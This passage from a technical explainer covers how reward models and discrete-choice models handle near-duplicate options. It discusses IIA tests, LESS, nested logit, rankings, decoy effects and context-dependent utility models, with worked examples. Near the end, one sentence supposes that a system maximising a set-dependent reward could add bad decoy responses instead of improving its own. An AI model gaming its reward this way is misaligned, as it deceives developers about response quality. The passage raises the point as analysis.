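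The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the true win rate of every pair. In practice, a language model often writes two new responses for each comparison, so each response appears only once. This was also true of the Paris study, where the neural network had to estimate win rates by generalising across similar embeddings. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one option with many comparisons. This would improve the win-rate estimates, but the developer would again have to decide where one group ends and the next begins.

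Unequal weights reduce the effective amount of data, which is already scarce. Each comparison's weight is the product of two response weights, so a few comparisons between isolated responses can dominate the fit. If a tenth of the responses have ten times the weight of the others, a standard rule of thumb for weighted samples implies that 1,000 comparisons provide about as much information as 110 equally weighted ones. The researchers also had to estimate the weights, using 100,000 random points for about 2,000 descriptions, an average of 50 per description.

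### Other approaches to clones

Procaccia and colleagues regard their weights as one of many possible schemes and note that Berriaud and Wattenhofer independently proposed another in 2025. A developer could also do without rewards by using maximal lotteries, which Halpern and colleagues describe. These lotteries assign probabilities to the responses so that no other set of probabilities would win a majority against them on average. They are unaffected by exact clones, but approximate clones can change them, however close the copies are. Suppose one response beats all the others and so gets a probability of 1. If the developer adds a near-copy that also beats the others, and 50.1 percent of people prefer it to the original, the copy gets a probability of 1 and the original gets 0. This change is harmless because the two responses are nearly the same.

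Real reward models compute all rewards from one formula or network, so they can't set each one freely, as the theorem assumes they can. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) uses examples with near-copies to show that such models can reverse a preference on which all the voters agree. The voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each represented as a weighted sum of a response's features.

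One of their examples needs only a single principle. Suppose it gives the first of two features a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0), and c is a near-copy of b with features (−0.01, 0.01). The principle rates c above b by 0.005. If the learned weight vector must have length 1, the best fit to all three comparisons is almost exactly (1, 0), which puts b above c. The comparisons with a involve much larger differences, so predicting them more confidently improves the fit more than ordering b and c correctly.

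The mistake about b and c is tiny, but the same learned weights also apply to responses that are further apart. If two new responses differ by (−1, 1), the principle favours one by 0.5, but the learned reward favours the other by almost 1.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that disagreement between principles can limit the fit in the same way, without any explicit constraint on its length. Reversals can then occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with one-hidden-layer networks that have bounded parameters and any fixed width of at least two. For linear rewards, they show that unanimous preferences are not reversed if the differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often and have the same length, and at least two principles point in different directions. Even then, the learned reward can contradict a majority of the principles.

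A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference to length 1, but a comparison between near-copies then counts as much as any other, whereas the weights that Procaccia and colleagues propose make it count for less. Rescaling suits Hollender and Kraiczy's setting, where each principle's judgments are free of error and even a small difference is informative. Human annotators who compare near-copies choose almost at random, so rescaling would amplify their noise. Directions are harder to balance than lengths, and Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether an embedding space has any meaningful standard of evenness. The weights of Procaccia and colleagues also depend on such a standard, since they give equal volumes of the embedding space equal importance.

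## Whether data can show which correction is right

Each correction so far requires the engineer to choose something by judgement, such as a bandwidth, a set of groups or a response space. It would be better to base this choice on people's behaviour, but whether that is possible depends on which choices and rankings a researcher collects. Data from a single choice set give almost no evidence about which correction is right, however many people choose from it.

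### One choice set fits both models

Dividing an option's weight by its density D is the same as subtracting log D from its reward:

exp(r(x)) / D(x) = exp(r(x) − log D(x)).

For a fixed choice set, LESS with reward r therefore gives exactly the same probabilities as the Boltzmann rule with reward r − log D. Suppose 40 percent of people pass an obstacle on the left, and 20 percent take each of three identical paths on the right. The Boltzmann rule fits these shares if the left path's reward is higher than the others by log 2, or 0.69. LESS fits them equally well if the left path's reward is lower by log 1.5, or 0.41. The two fits imply opposite preferences between left and right, and observing more choices from these four paths cannot show which is correct.

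Data from a second choice set can distinguish the Boltzmann rule from LESS. If the researcher removes two of the right-hand paths, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 67 percent of people will go left, while LESS predicts 40 percent. The second set has to change how crowded one option is relative to another. Adding a path far from all the others doesn't change the existing densities, and copying every path multiplies them all by the same factor. In both cases, the two models would still agree about the odds between the original paths.

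Data from one choice set may appear to favour LESS if the reward has to be a weighted sum of a few features, because log D is usually not such a sum and the Boltzmann learner can't include it in its reward. That evidence depends on the assumption that the true reward is linear in those features. A Boltzmann learner with a flexible neural network could learn r − log D as its reward and fit the data just as well.

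### Testing IIA

Economists have a standard test of IIA that seems to need only one choice set. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, fit the Boltzmann rule to everyone's choices, then delete one option along with the people who chose it and fit the rule again. Under IIA, the feature weights should be about the same both times. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights from the full and reduced data, the test statistic is

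T = (θ₂ − θ₁)ᵀ [cov(θ₂) − cov(θ₁)]⁻¹ (θ₂ − θ₁),

which follows a chi-square distribution in large samples if the model is correct.

Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or neither. When they left out the households without a dryer, the weight on operating cost almost tripled, from −0.013 to −0.036. The test statistic was 20.9 with 6 degrees of freedom, which rejects the model at the 1 percent level. They stress that a rejection can mean that IIA fails, that the model has the wrong features, or both.

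Another of their examples shows how easily the test can go wrong. It has three options and one feature, which only the first option has. The options could be a train, a red bus and a blue bus, with 500 of 1,000 travellers taking the train and 250 taking each bus. The train's estimated advantage is then log 2, both in the full data and after deleting the people who took the blue bus, so T is zero and the test detects no problem. But if these travellers don't care about the colour of a bus, half of them would still take the train without the blue bus, whereas the Boltzmann rule predicts that two thirds would.

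The test can also reject the model for the wrong reason. If 300 people take the red bus and 200 take the blue one, T is about 25 with one degree of freedom, but the difference may just be due to better seats on the red bus. In this example, the test only checks whether two options with the same recorded features are equally popular.

Paul Allison, writing for Statistical Horizons, uses the 1992 American presidential election to explain the general difficulty. Ross Perot was on the ballot in every state, so everyone who voted for Clinton or Bush could have voted for him. Deleting Perot's voters from the data therefore doesn't show how anyone would have voted without him. If the model is flexible enough to match the shares in every group of voters, the estimates with and without Perot's voters are always identical, and no test is possible. With a more restricted model the comparison can reveal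 something, but Allison doesn't recommend it.

Simulations in Cheng and Long's *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model* (2007) support his caution. The error rates of the common IIA tests depended on how the features were distributed. The results fit an earlier impression that the tests often reject IIA when the options seem distinct and often accept it when the options are close substitutes. Cheng and Long call tests based on a reduced choice set "unsatisfactory for applied work".

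A rejection also doesn't show which options are similar. Hausman and McFadden fitted a nested logit with the two dryers in one group, which gave a λ of 0.36 and a test statistic of 27 against the Boltzmann rule. An implausible version that grouped the gas dryer with having no dryer gave a statistic of 529, but it fitted far worse than the Boltzmann rule. The Boltzmann rule is a special case of the nested logit, so the nested logit can't fit worse at its true maximum, and their quick estimation method had evidently missed it. Comparing how well each grouping predicts new choices would be a better guide than the strength of the rejections.

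The test can also reject a model because people disagree, as with the dog and cat lovers. *Specification test on mixed logit models* (Hahn, Hausman and Lustig, 2020) extends the test to models in which people weight features differently but each person follows the Boltzmann rule. If the test rejects such a model, the differences in taste that the model already allows for can't be the reason.

### How many choices a general test needs

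Offering people different choice sets removes the main weakness of these tests, but researchers must then decide how many sets to offer. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, prove that in the worst case any test needs a number of choices at least proportional to √d/δ², apart from terms that depend on how the sets overlap. Here d is the sum of the sizes of all the choice sets, and δ is the smallest departure from IIA that the test should detect.

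The limit grows exponentially with the number of options when a test covers every possible choice set. Going from 10 options to 20 multiplies it by about 23, and going from 20 to 40 by nearly 900. If the test covers only pairs, doubling the number of options doubles the limit, but this doesn't prove that such an efficient test exists. If the researcher never offers some of the sets, a violation could occur in one of them, and in the worst case no test does better than guessing.

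Comparing LESS with the Boltzmann rule is a much smaller task than testing IIA in general, because the researcher knows which sets of options the two models' predictions differ on and can offer only those. It also helps to assign the sets at random, because otherwise people with different options may also have different tastes. Bobu and colleagues' study of drawn paths apparently did this. However, a targeted experiment reveals little about other violations of IIA.

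### What rankings add

Models that agree about first choices can disagree about the rest of a ranking. Suppose there is one path on the left and three nearly identical paths on the right, all equally good. As before, we extend LESS to rankings by reapplying it at each stage. This extension is not part of Bobu and colleagues' model.

With this extension, the left path comes first half the time. If it doesn't, the person chooses again between the left side and the right, and the left path again has a one-half chance of being picked. It comes last only if it loses three times in a row, which has probability 1/8. If the right-hand paths share all their noise, a single draw decides whether they all rank above or all rank below the left path.

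| Position of the left path | Plackett–Luce | LESS at every stage | Fully shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Third | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Last | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |

The contrast doesn't depend on a particular noise distribution. Suppose the left path beats any one right-hand path half the time and also beats all three at once half the time. If each person sorts the paths by a single set of values, then whenever the left path beats one of the others, it must beat them all. Otherwise, it loses to all three and comes last. So any random utility model that completely discounts the copies must put the left path last half the time. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate three-way rankings from choices.

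A small experiment could tell these predictions apart. Suppose 20 people each rank the four paths, and the researcher concludes that noise is shared if the left path comes last six or more times, and that people follow LESS otherwise. If people followed LESS at every stage, this rule would give the wrong answer about 3 percent of the time. If the copies shared all their noise, it would be wrong about 2 percent of the time. The predictions differ less when people discount the copies only partly. Under a nested logit with λ = 1/2, the left path comes first in 37 percent of rankings and last in 38 percent. LESS at every stage, with the similarity chosen to match that share of first places, puts it last in 19 percent.

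Rankings still can't distinguish shared noise from lasting disagreement if each person ranks only once. Suppose half the people favour the left path over any right-hand path by 19 to 1, the other half favour any right-hand path over the left by the same odds, and everyone follows the Plackett–Luce model. The left path then comes first 44 percent of the time and last 46 percent, much as it does with shared noise. Asking the same people to rank the paths on several occasions would show whether they change sides.

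A low share of last places would also fit two explanations. People might discount similar options as LESS does, or they might discount them in some other way and make a fresh decision at each stage. The researcher would need choices from the smaller sets as well to tell which explanation is right.

### When a bad copy helps the other option

LESS also makes the distinctive prediction that adding an option hardly anyone chooses can change the shares of the others. Suppose A and B are equally good and completely dissimilar, so each gets half of the choices. Now add C, which is almost identical to B in the features that determine similarity but so much worse that the exponential of its reward is only 5 percent of B's. B and C each have a density of about 2, so the weights are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.025 for C, and A's share rises from 50 to 66 percent.

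This violates regularity, so no random utility model with fixed values allows it.

Such violations are not confined to extreme cases. If w is the exponential of C's reward divided by that of B's, and s is the similarity between B and C, A's probability is

1 / (1 + (1 + w)/(1 + s)),

which is more than one half whenever w is less than s. Suppose the reward depends on a single feature with weight θ, and C is worse than B because it differs by a distance Δ in that feature. With the Gaussian kernel, w = exp(−θΔ) and s = exp(−Δ²/(2σ²)), so w is less than s whenever Δ is less than 2θσ². Whatever the bandwidth, a slightly worse path close enough to B therefore helps A, though the effect is tiny when C is almost as good as B.

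Psychologists have described the opposite reaction, called the attraction effect or decoy effect, in which adding an option C that is clearly worse than B moves people towards B. For example, C might cost the same as B but be of lower quality, while neither is clearly better or worse than A. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the finding to experiments that Huber, Payne and Puto published in 1982. The table compares what happens after adding the bad copy, assuming that the attraction effect adds 0.5 units to B's reward.

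| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% |
| B and C share all their noise | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| LESS | 65.6% | 32.8% | 1.6% |
| Boltzmann rule with an attraction effect | 37.1% | 61.1% | 1.9% |

A researcher could therefore learn a lot by adding one bad path and seeing whether A gains or loses. A clear gain for A would count against every random utility model, and a clear gain for B would count against LESS as well.

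It is unclear how far the attraction effect extends beyond the experiments that established it. Seshadri and Ugander point out that most attempts to reject IIA compare one pair with one set of three options. They add that the known effects often conflict in direction and size, so it is hard to predict what will happen across many larger sets. People comparing products can see at once when one has the same price as another but lower quality, whereas someone guiding a robot arm may never notice that one of the countless available movements is a worse version of another.

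In the compromise effect, an option becomes more attractive when it lies between two extremes. Suppose people split evenly between any two of a small, a medium and a large camera, but when all three are available, half choose the medium one and a quarter choose each of the others. The train and the two buses have the same shares. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the medium camera benefits from being in the middle or the small and large cameras are near-duplicates, though the second explanation seems absurd. Rankings would help, because people who put one bus first should put the other second, whereas people who put the large camera first would probably put the medium one second.

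### Learning context effects from choices

Instead of choosing one of these effects in advance, a researcher can fit a model that allows for many of them. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, propose the context-dependent utility model, in which every option can raise or lower the reward of every other option:

P(x | S) = exp(Σ u(x, z)) / Σ exp(Σ u(y, z)).

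The inner sums run over the other options z in S, and the outer sum over every option y in S. The number u(x, z) describes how the presence of z affects x. The Boltzmann rule is the special case in which u(x, z) is minus the reward of z. Ragain and Ugander note that the model is not a random utility model, because an option's value can change with the set.

The model has n(n − 1) − 1 free parameters for n options. With 20 options, that is 379, compared with 19 for the Boltzmann rule and more than 9 million for a model that lets every choice set have its own probabilities. A low-rank version reduces the number by giving each option two short vectors, one for how other options affect it and one for how it affects them.

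Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size can't determine the parameters, so neither pairwise comparisons alone nor choices from sets of four alone are enough. Choices from all sets of two different sizes are enough if at least one of the sizes is neither two nor n.

The model can reproduce the example of the train and two buses, but it handles larger numbers of duplicates badly. To keep the train's share at one half when a second bus arrives, the model has to give the train an advantage of log 2 over each bus. Each further bus adds the same advantage again, so with n buses the train's share is

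2ⁿ⁻¹ / (2ⁿ⁻¹ + n).

This model predicts that 57 percent of passengers take the train when there are three buses and 98 percent when there are ten, which is far too many, whereas the Boltzmann rule predicts too few. A correction for n copies should reduce each copy's log-weight by log n, as LESS does, but adding up pairwise effects reduces it in proportion to n − 1.

In practice, most choice sets contain few exact copies, and the model predicts well. Seshadri and colleagues used it to test IIA in two surveys of travel around San Francisco, with 5,029 trips to work and 3,157 shopping trips. They rejected IIA with a p-value of 10⁻⁷, and their model predicted choices left out of the fitting better than the Boltzmann rule or a mixture of Boltzmann choosers did. In simulations with six options, their test wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5 percent of the time, as it should. A test against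 the fully general model wrongly rejected IIA far too often until the sample was very large.

The travel data can't show that the available options changed anyone's tastes. The options people had probably depended on whether they owned a car and where they lived, which also affect how they like to travel. If car owners dislike buses, a model without personal data may make it look as if having the option to drive makes buses less attractive.

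Zhang and colleagues' model, DeepHalo, is a neural network that extends this approach to options with features and to interactions among more than two options. It first computes a representation of each option from its features. Each layer then averages information from all the options in the set and uses the average to adjust each option's representation. In the basic version, the first layer captures the effect of one other option, the second adds the joint effect of two others, and so on, so a researcher can limit the complexity of the interactions by limiting the number of layers.

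The table shows how well several models predicted new choices from only the list of available options. It gives the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to people's actual choices, calculated from the losses Zhang and colleagues report.

| Model | Hotel bookings | Shopping trips | Trips to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule | 46.1% | 17.8% | 38.7% |
| Effects of single other options | 46.9% | 20.8% | 44.2% |
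| Ordinary neural network | 47.1% | 21.2% | 44.4% |
| DeepHalo | 47.3% | 21.7% | 44.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from letting single options affect each other, and the more complex interactions add little. The ordinary network must also capture context effects, although Zhang and colleagues say it ignores them. Without features, no model with one fixed reward per option can fit the training data better than the Boltzmann rule, and the network fitted much better. So DeepHalo predicts only slightly better than an unstructured model of context.

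Features can matter more than context effects in predicting choices. In 81,086 records of travel in London, the Boltzmann rule assigned an average probability of 42 percent to the choices people made. The best model without context effects reached 51 percent, and DeepHalo, which includes them, reached 53 percent.

DeepHalo's other advantage is that a researcher can limit its interactions before training. When Zhang and colleagues instead removed the complex interactions from an ordinary network after training, it fit the shopping data much worse. The simple and complex terms had adapted to each other during training, so the simple ones were not meaningful on their own.

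### What a reward means when it depends on the set

LESS and models of shared noise keep one reward for each option and use similarity only to explain how people choose. In the context-dependent models, the quantity that replaces the reward changes with the set of options, and its meaning is less clear.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with invented market shares for Pepsi, Coke, 7-Up and Sprite. Half the customers want a cola, and those who do almost always take Pepsi if it is available. Without Pepsi, Coke and 7-Up each have a 50 percent share. Adding Pepsi cuts Coke's share to 1 percent and leaves 7-Up's unchanged, so the log-odds of Coke against 7-Up fall by log 50, or 3.9. Zhang and colleagues describe this as Pepsi lowering Coke's utility relative to 7-Up. But customers may like Coke as much as before and simply prefer Pepsi, and a random utility model can reproduce every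 share in the example.

Only such changes in log-odds have a definite value in these models. The data don't determine how much of the change belongs to Coke and how much to 7-Up, or what either would be worth on its own, unless the researcher adds a convention. This hardly matters for predicting sales, because every convention gives the same probabilities. But it matters for a robot that has to decide which drink to bring, because the right decision depends on whether Coke has become a worse drink or is merely chosen less often.

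Sometimes the right answer depends on the other options in the set. Seshadri and colleagues also fitted their model to 3,355 choices in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. A beach is the right answer when the other two photographs show mountains, but not when they show another beach and a mountain, so no fixed reward for the beach could describe these choices.

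The developer of a language model usually wants to know how good a response is to someone who will see only that response. If the reward depends on the set of options, the developer must first pick a set to compare against. In the example of the train and two buses, pairwise comparisons give all three options the same reward, while the Boltzmann reward fitted to the full set puts the train ahead by 0.69. The choice of set matters even more when there is an attraction effect, where a bad response beside B makes people choose B more often. A system that maximises B's reward in that set could then add bad responses instead of improving B.

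Researchers could avoid some of this ambiguity by setting the rewards themselves, for example by paying participants a known amount for each path. They could then add near-duplicate paths and see how choices depart from the Boltzmann rule. The payments would have to outweigh whatever else people like about the paths, but not be so large that everyone takes the best-paid one, because researchers could learn nothing about the noise from choices that didn't vary.
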